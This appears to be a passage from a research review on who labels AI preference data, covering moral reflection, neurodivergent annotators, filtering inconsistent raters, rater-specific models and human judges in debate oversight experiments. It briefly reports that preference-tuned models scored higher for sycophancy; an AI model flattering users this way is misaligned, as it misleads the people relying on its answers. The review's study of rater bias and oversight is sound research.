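Some preference labels record moral judgements. If a user asks whether to report a friend who stole from work, a rater comparing two replies may have to weigh loyalty against honesty. Raters who reflect more might weigh them differently, and no answer key could show that their choice is more accurate.

Psychologists have mostly studied the link between reflection and morality with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save several. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found that people who took a cognitive reflection test before the dilemmas were more willing to accept the harm than people who took it afterwards. The test's trick problems may have made the first group distrust their initial reaction, which was to refuse.

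The link between reflection and moral judgment seems to depend on how researchers measure reflection. In *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, Byrd and Conway (2019) separated people's concern for the best overall outcome from their reluctance to cause harm. Scores on reflection problems that involve arithmetic predicted only the concern for outcomes, while scores on logic problems without arithmetic predicted both. People who do well on the arithmetic problems may therefore be more comfortable counting lives, without being more reflective about morality in general.

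This may not carry over to preference data, because choosing whom to sacrifice is very different from choosing between two polite replies about a friend. Still, developers have reason to be careful about using trick problems as a hiring test. A test heavy on arithmetic could select raters who care more about outcomes, which would change the values in the reward model when the developer only meant to remove careless workers. To check, the developer could have everyone label the same moral questions before applying the cut-off, then compare the labels from those who passed and those who failed.

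## What disabled and neurodivergent raters label differently

Several research teams have recorded whether the people labeling text are disabled or neurodivergent, then studied their labels. Most of this work concerns language about disability, such as whether a Reddit comment insults autistic people. Lived experience probably matters more for those judgments than for most of a rater's work, so any difference may not be the same size when raters compare answers on an unrelated topic, such as cooked rice.

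### Labelling anti-autistic language

Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, asked six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, to label social media posts that mentioned autism. An autistic researcher led the project, and all six annotators had training on autism. After each round, the team discussed the disputed posts with the annotators and changed the task in response to their complaints.

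The annotators first labeled posts as explicitly ableist (openly prejudiced against disabled people), implicitly ableist or not ableist. Their agreement was about −0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an "unrelated" option raised it to about 0.2. Separating prejudice against autistic people from prejudice against disabled people in general raised it only slightly more. Agreement became moderate when the team stopped distinguishing explicit from implicit prejudice and asked mainly whether a post was anti-autistic.

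The team also tried a format close to a preference label, in which annotators saw two sentences and chose the more ableist one. This took twice as long as labelling single sentences and produced the lowest agreement of the three techniques compared at that stage. Some pairs may have contained two harmless sentences, leaving annotators no basis for a choice. The improvement over the earlier rounds is harder to interpret because the annotators had practised and discussed more before each new round. The experiment included four neurodivergent people and two others, which is far too few to compare the groups.

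*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset from some of the same researchers, shows which sentences divide people. Nine undergraduates, at least three of whom identified as neurodivergent, labelled 2,400 Reddit sentences, with three people labelling each. Agreement was 0.25, the same as for the chatbot comparisons in PreferRead, and about 10% of the sentences were labelled ableist by majority vote.

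Of 100 highly disputed sentences, 48 used medical terms or stereotypes about autism, and others needed more context than the neighbouring sentences gave. A phrase like "high-functioning" might come from a stranger ranking autistic people by usefulness or from an autistic person asking for advice. The annotators often couldn't tell which it was, and the majority label for such sentences was "not ableist".

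Annotators who took longer to finish agreed less with the others (a correlation of −0.64). The researchers report this as statistically significant (p = 0.0096), but with one data point for each of the nine annotators, the p-value would be about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They suspect that the slower annotators had forgotten more of the training session. Finishing late may also have had nothing to do with reading slowly. A developer who judged annotators by agreement alone would still have rated the late finishers lower.

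### Weighting people by their attitudes

If people disagree about what insults autistic people, a researcher might want to give more weight to those who know the subject best. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, built such a system from three tests that the nine AUTALIC annotators had taken:

- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient has 50 statements about autistic traits, such as often noticing small sounds that others miss.
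- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale asks, for example, whether people with autism should have the opportunity to go to university.
- An Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts words when autism shares a key with pleasant words and when it shares one with unpleasant words.

The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning more autistic traits, more acceptance or less implicit bias. The average of the three is the annotator's trust score, R. Dividing it by the average for the annotator's team gives a weight, W:

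R = (traits + acceptance + low implicit bias) / 3

W = R / (team average of R)

A rater with a trust score of 0.82 on a team that averages 0.70 gets a weight of 1.17. A sentence counts as ableist if the weighted average of its labels (1 for ableist, 0 for not) is above 0.5.

The weights ran from 0.881 to 1.168, too narrow a range to overturn a two-to-one vote. In a team of three, the weights add up to 3, so one person would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two. If only the annotator with a weight of 1.168 calls a sentence ableist, the weighted average is 1.168 / 3, or 0.39, and the sentence still counts as not ableist. The weights could matter where one label is missing and the other two annotators disagree.

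The measured effect was correspondingly small. The researchers compared the labels with those of eight language models under seven kinds of prompt. Weighting lowered agreement between models and people by 0.012 on average, and lowered it in 84% of the combinations. The models' ranking barely changed. The paper concludes that majority voting significantly underweights autistic and autism-accepting views, but the arithmetic offers little support for this because the weighted system follows the majority in almost every case.

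A more serious objection would become pressing if the weights were larger. A developer who decides in advance that people with favourable attitudes to autism are better judges of anti-autistic language has partly decided what counts as anti-autistic before anyone labels a sentence. The AUTALIC annotators' training had already decided another part of this by teaching them to see the medical view of autism as a source of prejudice. An autistic person who regards autism as a disorder might well disagree with that.

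The researchers defend the weights by arguing that they track reliability as well as opinion. The three annotators with many autistic traits had an agreement score of 0.208, while the three with the most bias scored only 0.016. But one person in the biased group gave non-neutral labels to 99.3% of the items, compared with 28% to 44% for everyone else. An ordinary check for careless answering would probably have caught that person without any questions about attitudes to autism.

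The effect of weighting the annotators also depended on which of the three tests was used. Weighting by implicit bias alone moved the labels further from the models' answers. Weighting by stated acceptance moved them closer, because the more accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no clear difference. So the choice of test determines which labels count as "closer to the autistic community". A fairer trial would fix the weights first and then check whether the weighted labels predict the judgements of a separate, larger panel of autistic people better than the plain majority does.

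### Long COVID and common sense

Disability can also change which answer to an everyday question is correct. In *Common Sense or Ableism?* (2026), Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues studied three benchmarks that developers use to test models' common sense. In one question, about what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid, the official answer is a full stomach. For a person with Long COVID (symptoms that persist after the infection), indigestion may be the more likely answer.

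Five of the researchers checked 300 questions from each benchmark. They flagged a question if its official answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for someone with Long COVID, autism or impaired vision. Two of the five had each condition. For 15.5% of the questions, at least one researcher flagged the answer for a condition they had themselves. The table gives the results for Long COVID.

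| Benchmark | Flagged by at least one of the two with Long COVID | Flagged by both | Agreement between those two | Agreement among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA (everyday physical tasks) | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| CommonsenseQA (general scenarios) | 9.7% | 1.7% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

That means at least one of the two people with Long COVID flagged about 73 of the 900 questions, and both flagged 11. If they had flagged equal numbers at random, both would have flagged only about two of the same questions, so they seem to have noticed something in common. They still differed on most of the questions that either flagged.

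Some flags are also debatable. One question describes Jordan, who rests every afternoon after a huge meal and, according to the benchmark, feels "pretty full". An annotator objected that Jordan might have Long COVID and feel exhausted. That is possible, but it doesn't make fullness extremely unlikely. The annotators were also the study's authors and knew what they were looking for. The breakfast question is a stronger example, and a pool of raters without stomach trouble could easily fail to flag it.

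The two annotators with autism agreed with each other clearly more than the others did on only one benchmark, CommonsenseQA (0.29 against 0.01). For impaired vision, agreement was no better than chance, even between the two annotators who had it. Halevy and colleagues suggest that this is because glasses correct those annotators' sight in most situations, so the impairment affects their daily lives only during certain activities, such as swimming.

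### How language models compare

Halevy and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 to flag the same questions. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the questions people had flagged and its accuracy on the rest, so guessing gives 50%. For Long COVID, scores ranged from 39% to 51%. The models mostly failed by missing questions that people had flagged.

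The standard is noisy because a flag from either person counted as correct. If the two people with Long COVID flagged equal numbers, either of them would score about 79% against the combined list, even though they each helped write it. The models scored well below that too. In a second test, the researchers told the models about the person's disability and let them change their answers. Results improved in 15 of 27 cases, up to 70% for Llama on autism in social situations.

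Models that classify language about autism flag some acceptable sentences and miss some anti-autistic ones. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on sentences that two autistic graduate students had labelled the same way. The models often flagged "aspie", a word some autistic people use for themselves, even in plain self-description. They also failed to flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, although their prompts contained 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic for that reason. *AUTALIC* cites earlier work by Phutane and co-authors, who also found that models classifying ableist speech overlook context and so flag too much.

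Telling a model to answer as an autistic person doesn't seem to fix this. With such prompts, the models' labels in *Annotator Positionality as Signal* agreed about as weakly with those of annotators who had many autistic traits (0.099) as with those of annotators who had few (0.098). Those models are much smaller than today's leading ones, which may do better. But a developer who replaces human raters with AI feedback shouldn't assume that such a prompt will represent the people missing from the rater pool.

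### Length, layout and directness

None of these annotators chose between two ordinary chatbot answers, so their labels can't show whether autistic raters prefer direct or literal wording. For ADHD, the evidence is mostly indirect. Mockaitytė summarises a 2025 study in which Carik and co-authors examined what neurodivergent people wrote on Reddit about language models. In most of the ADHD community's discussions, people were frustrated with having to write prompts or with not getting the answers they wanted, and in a fifth they complained of a bias towards neurotypical people. Complaints that a model failed to keep the writer's own voice were more common in the autism and social anxiety communities. People with a grievance are more likely to post, and other users may have the same complaints, so these figures don't measure a difference in preference.

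Mockaitytė also cites research in which adults with ADHD used more words than others to tell the same story, and infers that training a model towards concise answers could exclude their style. But people who write at length don't necessarily want to read at length. Other research in the same review found that adults with ADHD lose focus faster over time, so they might prefer shorter answers, or long ones split into short sections. Only a direct comparison could show which of these tendencies affects a rater's preferences more.

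The evidence on layout is firmer, though it concerns reading performance. Zorzi and co-authors (2012), in *Extra-Large Letter Spacing Improves Reading in Dyslexia*, found that dyslexic children read faster and made fewer errors when letters were further apart. This makes it reasonable to guess that dyslexic adults would choose a spacious answer over a dense one, but doesn't show that they would. For screen-reader users, the code behind the text also matters. They can jump between headings if the page marks them as headings, but a bold line that looks like a heading to a sighted rater may give a blind rater nothing to jump to. If the rating screen strips out the formatting, the two raters aren't comparing the same answers.

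### Autism, moral judgement and framing

Psychologists have compared autistic and non-autistic adults on tasks that resemble parts of a rater's job, with mixed results. In *Impaired Theory of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism*, Moran, Young and co-authors (2011) had both groups judge actions with harmful or neutral intentions and harmful or neutral outcomes. Non-autistic participants judged accidental harm less severely than a failed attempt to cause harm. Autistic participants did not reliably judge the two differently, apparently because they gave less weight to the innocent intention. The groups did not differ in their judgments of attempted or intentional harm.

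Studies conflict on how autistic adults judge sacrificial dilemmas. Gleichgerrcht and co-authors (2013) found that autistic adults were more willing than others to endorse harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and personal. Patil and co-authors (2016), in *Divergent Roles of Autistic and Alexithymic Traits in Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, found no overall difference, which they explained by two opposing associations. Autistic traits were associated with less willingness to cause the harm, while alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is common but not universal among autistic people, was associated with more. The studies may therefore conflict partly because their samples differed in how many people had alexithymia.

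Framing effects occur when the wording of an option changes what people choose. De Martino and co-authors (2008) offered people a sum of money and a choice between a gamble and a certain amount, described as either money kept or money lost. The wording influenced autistic adults less than it influenced the others. If that carried over to rating, autistic raters might be less swayed by an answer's confident tone, which would be valuable in a rater pool. However, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism*, Taylor and co-authors (2022) tested the broader theory that autistic people rely more on deliberate thought and less on intuition, and found no such link.

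Several of these experiments used small groups of autistic adults without an intellectual disability, so they provide little evidence about autistic people in general. Preference data also rarely include scenarios like accidental poisonings or runaway trolleys. The nearest case is perhaps a reply to a user who has hurt a friend by mistake, where raters who weigh intention and outcome differently could plausibly prefer different replies.

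### What a rating format leaves out

Even a varied pool of raters can produce narrow data if the feedback form gives them no way to express what they think. Mockaitytė's conceptual bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology makes this argument about adults with ADHD. A rater who must choose between two answers can't reject both for the same mistaken assumption. With only a thumbs-up, a rater can't show which part of a long answer describes someone's experience well and which part gets it wrong. Mockaitytė argues that such formats are hardest on people who need more words to explain themselves, and recommends open text or more nuanced feedback.

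The first two points apply to everyone, which strengthens the case for a "neither" option but weakens the case that the form is especially unfair to people with ADHD. To show that special unfairness, researchers would have to give raters with and without ADHD both a restrictive form and an open one, and check whether the open form changes the recorded preference more for raters with ADHD.

An open-text comment box suits raters who like to explain at length, but it is another obstacle for those with dyslexia or painful hands. The extra detail is also useless if the developer discards it before training, as happened with the detail from the eight-point scales.

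In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, adding an "unrelated" option helped the annotators, but adding further categories did little to improve agreement. The annotators asked for finer distinctions when working alone, but settled on a yes-or-no question after discussing the labels as a group. One annotator also changed a label from implicitly to explicitly ableist after talking about what "atypical" implies, which a form that didn't allow revisions would have prevented.

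Researchers could also ask raters about their own perspective. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger et al., 2026) invited crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shaped their labels. Such explanations could reveal reasons that a binary choice hides, though the choice-blindness experiment showed that raters' explanations are fallible.

### Why a diagnosis says little about a preference

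People with the same diagnosis often differ more from one another than their group differs from everyone else. Suppose autistic people like literal answers half a standard deviation more, on average, than non-autistic people do, which would be a sizeable difference in psychology. About 31% of autistic people would still like them less than the average non-autistic person does. If a developer picked one person from each group at random, the autistic person would like literal answers more only 64% of the time.

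Actual attitudes show the same overlap. According to a survey cited in *AUTALIC*, 87% of autistic American adults prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", so a model that always used "autistic person" would still use the wrong term for about one in eight of them. The annotators with many autistic traits also varied more in implicit bias towards autism than the others did, although only three annotators had many such traits.

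Disabled raters are still needed, because even a varied group can notice things that nobody outside it would. But the variation within a group counts against hiring one person to represent a condition. If the two people with Long COVID flagged equal numbers of questions, either one checking the benchmark alone would have missed about 31 of the 73 that the pair found. A developer concerned with how answers read would learn more by asking raters whether they use a screen reader, how fast they read and which layouts tire them than by asking for a diagnosis.

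## What happens to labels and models when the rater pool changes

Hiring a wider range of raters helps users only if it changes the model. The most direct test is to train copies of one model on labels from different groups and compare how the copies behave. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with groups that differed in gender, politics and ethnicity.

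### Training on different groups' labels

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filters, so many of them were offensive.

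Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are probably differences in odds, so the average scores differed by less.

Ali and colleagues then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each contrast and repeated the training on seven models. GPT-4o mini scored the results, and its scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time. In the table, 0.05 means five percentage points.

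| Labels used for training | Trait measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Five-point instead of yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |

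Changing the rater group changed the model's behaviour about as much as changing the rating scale did. The gap between women's and men's labels was about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. The effects were also narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

In each contrast, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Leniency alone shouldn't cause this if the model learns from comparisons, because adding a point to both responses' ratings doesn't change the gap between them. Either the groups disagreed about which responses were better, or leniency affected how the ratings were turned into pairs.

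The result was consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A different sample of 138 might have produced a different gap. Agreement within each group was also modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A useful control would be to train models on ratings from two random samples of White participants and measure how much the models differ by chance.

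Keeping all the ratings may also have worked better for more than one reason. About three people rated each response, so keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 examples per trait, while picking one rating at random left 1,761. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also left only one label per response and still lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Majority votes lowered it by 0.158, only slightly more than the 0.146 from random picks. An average preserves some of the minority's opinion, which a majority vote discards. Training only on responses where everyone agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but this excluded about 85% of the responses.

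### The missing test with cognitive groups

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with groups that differ in thinking style, attention or reading speed. Ali and colleagues recorded none of these traits, and their screening may have reduced the variation in them. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the team required a platform approval rating above 95%, used two attention checks and excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. It also checked for people who gave the same rating on all five scales. The team removed about a quarter of its recruits.

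In the closest study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used DPO to adapt simplified German texts to the preferences of people with intellectual disabilities. Their models serve that group specifically. It remains an open question how a general chatbot changes when its rater pool includes or excludes such people.

Changing the rater pool is likely to affect at least the length of a model's answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models trained on people's preferences wrote longer first replies than untuned ones, by 71 characters, or about a dozen words, and that the difference over a whole conversation was 297 characters. The tuned models also scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. People preferred the tuned models, but much less clearly once the researchers accounted for length. If preference training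 can lengthen answers, labels from slow readers might shorten them, though slow readers may like long answers as much as anyone.

To test whether raters' reading speed affects a model's answers, researchers could give several hundred raters a timed reading test, train one model on labels from the slower half and another on labels from the faster half, and compare the length and layout of the two models' answers. Comparing models trained on random halves would show how much difference to expect by chance. The prompts should be ordinary ones, because Ali and colleagues chose a subject on which men and women were likely to disagree, and the effects they found may be larger than those for everyday questions.

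### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers also change a rater pool when they remove people whose answers look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to examine how this affects harm ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100.

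Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for people who gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). But only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical replies, so some of the others may reflect real differences in quality. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gave 55% for PRISM across a much larger set of pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

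The strictest comparison used 44 pairs in which the same person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by preference.

For the filtering analysis, the team used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

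inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers treat as a sign of a stable preference. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores.

This ratio is a questionable measure of stability. For example, five prompts about weapons might include two that are moderately dangerous and three that are very dangerous. A strict rater scores all five at 100, so the variance and the ratio are both zero. A lenient rater scores the moderately dangerous prompts at 30 and the very dangerous ones at 90, and gets a ratio near 1 if their other scores are a similar mix. A rater who clicks at random also gets about 1. Yet the strict and lenient raters might each repeat their own scores exactly if they rated the prompts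 again next week.

The main finding is that inconsistent raters were more lenient. The half of the pool with lower ratios scored prompts 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements lower harm ratings. But part of the gap may arise because the measure counts distinguishing between moderate and severe harm as inconsistency.

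They also describe the 13-point gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the pool's average by only about 6.6 points.

The published figure for changed labels, 18.6%, needs a similar correction. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the full pool, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 is 18.7% of 150. Removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

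Removing any half of the raters would change some labels. If the share of raters who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the 150 prompts, removing a random half would flip about six labels. The filter flipped seventeen, well above that, so it probably does more than shrink the pool. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a typical dataset would probably have fewer flips. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter makes a reward model better.

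### No preference, or a hard task

A rater may be inconsistent because they don't care which response wins, or because they care but find the text hard to read. A filter that compares a rater's answers to repeated questions removes both kinds of rater.

In the earlier example, Ruth mildly prefers an answer and reads carefully, while Omar strongly prefers it but often loses his place. Each picks it 73% of the time, so if they see the pair twice, each has only a 61% chance of making the same choice both times (0.73² + 0.27²). A developer who drops every rater whose consistency is below 70% loses both of them. Dropping Ruth does little harm because she would be nearly as happy with the other answer, but dropping Omar removes a strong preference that other slow readers may share.

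Inconsistent ratings of a greeting suggest that the rater had no preference to begin with. But one PluriHarms rater gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the rater forming a preference on the spot from the wording. The same scores could also come from a rater who firmly opposes sabotaging reactors but doesn't know what "manipulating boron levels" does.

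Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, values and empathy explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. They conclude that developers can't use these traits to screen for inconsistency in advance. But their data included no test of attention or reading, so they can't show whether the people with high ratios found the prompts harder to read.

Researchers could separate reading difficulty from indifference by repeating the same comparisons under easier conditions. They might give Omar more time, shorter sessions or software that reads the answers aloud. If this let him follow the text as well as Ruth does, he would pick his favourite 98% of the time, because his preference is much stronger than hers. Ruth would stay near 73%, because she had no trouble reading the answers. The answers would have to stay the same, since splitting a dense paragraph into steps could change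 which answer Omar prefers.

A few other records would help:

- Comparisons with a known right answer, as long as the real ones, would show how often a rater misreads text of that length.
- An "unsure" button would let people without a preference say so.
- A reading test would show whether inconsistency rises with text length mainly among slow readers.

Asking people why they changed their minds would be weaker evidence, since the choice-blindness experiment found that people readily explain choices they never made.

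Repeating comparisons is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 give only a rough score. A rater who would agree with themselves 61% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%, so a strict cut-off would remove some raters by bad luck. Repeats are better for finding raters who need a second look than for learning why they were inconsistent.

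### Models that keep raters separate

Jury learning, which Gordon and co-authors introduced in 2022, allows a developer to postpone deciding which raters to remove. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would label a new text. The developer then chooses a jury, for example one in which a fifth of the members are slow readers, and the jurors' predicted labels decide the result.

Distributional reward models learn the spread of scores for each answer as well as the average, so they can show that raters are split without identifying who is on which side. They work with anonymous labels, but the developer can't use them to predict what slow readers would choose.

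In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared how closely several rater-specific models predicted individual people's ratings of unfamiliar texts. Their own model uses the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics to select two or three small specialist networks for each prediction.

Their model was the most accurate for every demographic group on a large dataset of toxic comments, and for most groups on datasets about offensiveness and doctor–patient conversations. Jury learning was often second best, but did much worse on the toxic comments. On a dataset about chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, a general language model did best. Keeping raters separate therefore seems most useful when people disagree a lot and the model has relevant information about them.

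The information a model uses about raters need not be demographic. On the doctor–patient conversations, a simple method that used only the identities of the rater and the text beat a language model that received descriptions of the raters' demographics. In the PluriHarms data, Li and colleagues could explain only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores from raters' traits alone, and 6.9% with combinations of traits, but tailoring predictions to individual raters still improved the predictions. A developer may learn more about Omar from his previous ratings than from his demographic details.

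That requires many ratings from Omar, which most datasets don't have.

| Dataset | Raters | Raters per item | Items per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (Xu and colleagues) | 123 | 123 | 350 |
| PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Offensiveness (Xu and colleagues) | 262 | 8.7 | About 50 |
| Toxic comments (Xu and colleagues) | 17,172 | 4.7 | About 30 |
| Doctor–patient conversations (Xu and colleagues) | 589 | 3.3 | About 13 |
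| Gender-related responses (Ali and colleagues) | 1,095 | 3.1 | 5 |

Datasets in which everyone rated everything are small because they are expensive to collect. Large preference datasets divide the items among many raters. More than 6,400 people took part in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), but only three to five of them compared each pair of answers. Two raters may have few pairs in common, which makes it harder to tell whether they differ in taste or just saw different texts. Developers also need to keep a stable identifier for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person.

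Ratings from people who were not in the training data are also harder to predict. In most of the datasets that Xu and colleagues used, at least 85% of the raters in the test set had also appeared in training. In the toxic comment dataset, 40% had, which might be why jury learning did poorly there. Nearly all of a chatbot's users are absent from its reward model's training data.

Modeling raters individually also doesn't determine whose preferences should win. If a jury matches the invented pool in which a minority has strong preferences, a majority vote will still choose the dense paragraph over the short steps. The developer could add slow readers to the jury or give strong preferences more weight, but needs a reason for either.

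### When an unrepresentative pool is a defect

The standard for calling a rater pool biased depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designer's own judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public.

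| Role of the raters | What a good label matches | When having few slow readers is a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | What the designer would choose | If it makes the labels a worse guide to what the designer wants |
| Evidence about a fact | The truth | If slow readers would notice errors or harms that others miss |
| Evidence about a community's views | The views people actually hold | If slow readers hold different views and are under-represented |
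| Authority of the public | The outcome of a fair process | If slow readers had less chance of selection, even if the labels would have been the same |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. By that standard, the raters' resemblance to the researchers was not a defect. But Coyne accepts that if a designer wants whatever users find helpful, the users' views become the standard. Rejecting raters who disagree with the designer then works against the designer's goal.

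Ali and colleagues found that models trained on White and liberal participants' labels scored higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black and conservative participants' labels, and they call these differences improvements. GPT-4o mini produced the scores, with human experts as a check. But if the labels' role is to show how a community receives a response, Black participants' higher ratings are part of what the developer is trying to measure. The experiment shows that the rater pool changed the model, but not which group's labels made it worse.

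Filtering out inconsistent raters makes the most sense when the labels are evidence about a fact, since a person who keeps changing their answer can't be right every time. It is riskier for learning a community's views, because the people who find the task hard may want something different from the rest. It is difficult to defend at all when raters serve as an authority. Coyne argues that this authority comes partly from random or representative selection, and a random sample is no longer random after a screen has removed a quarter of it. Weighting raters by their attitudes, as in the study of anti-autistic language, raises the same concern.

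Coyne suggests that developers collect labels for different qualities from different groups. Experts could check medical facts, a representative sample could judge what is offensive, and randomly chosen citizens could decide how a model handles political controversies. Designers would decide most matters of style because they have a right to choose their product's style. This would require more work than using a single pool, but it would stop developers from applying one agreement test to every kind of question.

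Length and layout don't fit neatly into that scheme. A company may choose a cheerful tone over a formal one without consulting anybody. But when Omar stops reading before the warning about leaving rice out to cool, the layout has affected his safety as well as his enjoyment. Whether slow readers reach the warning is a question of fact, which a developer could test by showing them the response and asking how they would cool the rice.

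## Debate and other oversight experiments with single human judges

Oversight experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes, which they can't do with most preference labels. This makes the experiments a good place to check whether some kinds of people judge better than others.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell urged researchers to test debate on people before using it to train AI systems. They wanted to know how well people judge debates by default, whether researchers can pick out good judges in advance, whether good judges on one subject are also good on others, and whether practice or teaching helps. Ideally, researchers would pick judges without an answer key, for instance by comparing each person's verdicts with other people's, because they hope to use debate on questions that nobody can yet answer.

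Most later experiments instead test whether the average judge does better with debate or with consultancy. They also provide some evidence about differences between judges, much of it as a by-product.

### Debates about stories

Parrish and co-authors ran two experiments in 2022 with hard reading-comprehension questions. People who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage then chose between the answers within a time limit. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, although extracts that people had picked from the passage did. In the second experiment, adding a round of counter-arguments didn't improve accuracy either.

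The time limit makes it hard to say what these results mean for slow readers. Each added argument gives the judge more text to read in the same few minutes. The extra reading could hurt someone like Omar, who loses his place in dense prose, more than the content of the arguments helps him.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could stop when they chose, and they did better in debate than in consultancy. The researchers traced most of the wrong verdicts to the debaters and consultants. In 46% of the mistakes in debates between people, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the evidence. The researchers expect that better debaters would stop missing key points, but that better consultants would make the obscuring of evidence a worse problem.

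Their judges learned the right answer after every session, so they had many chances to improve. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, when the judges had probably had more practice. That should have helped consultancy, so practice is unlikely to explain why debate did better. We can't tell from the experiment how much a judge can learn, because everyone got the same feedback.

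### Twenty-one selected judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story questions, with language models (mainly GPT-4 Turbo) as debaters. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the two answers.

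The team recruited 30 people through a referral-based platform, trained them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Neither criterion needs an answer key, as Irving and Askell had hoped. But selecting for good explanations, like giving raters a writing test, could exclude people who judge well but write badly. We also can't tell from the 21 who stayed whether the other nine would have been less accurate.

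Of the sixteen judges who later filled in a questionnaire, twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge than shorter ones and six saw no difference, so at most one found longer arguments harder. This would be surprising in a random group of adults, and it suggests that few of these judges struggled with long text.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts to find the causes. Inattention, meaning that the judge had misread the session or missed key evidence, contributed to 25% of the mistakes in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Because judges made far fewer mistakes in debates, these percentages exaggerate how demanding debate was compared with consultancy. They work out to roughly 15 debates and 11 consultancies, or about 3% and 2% of all sessions.

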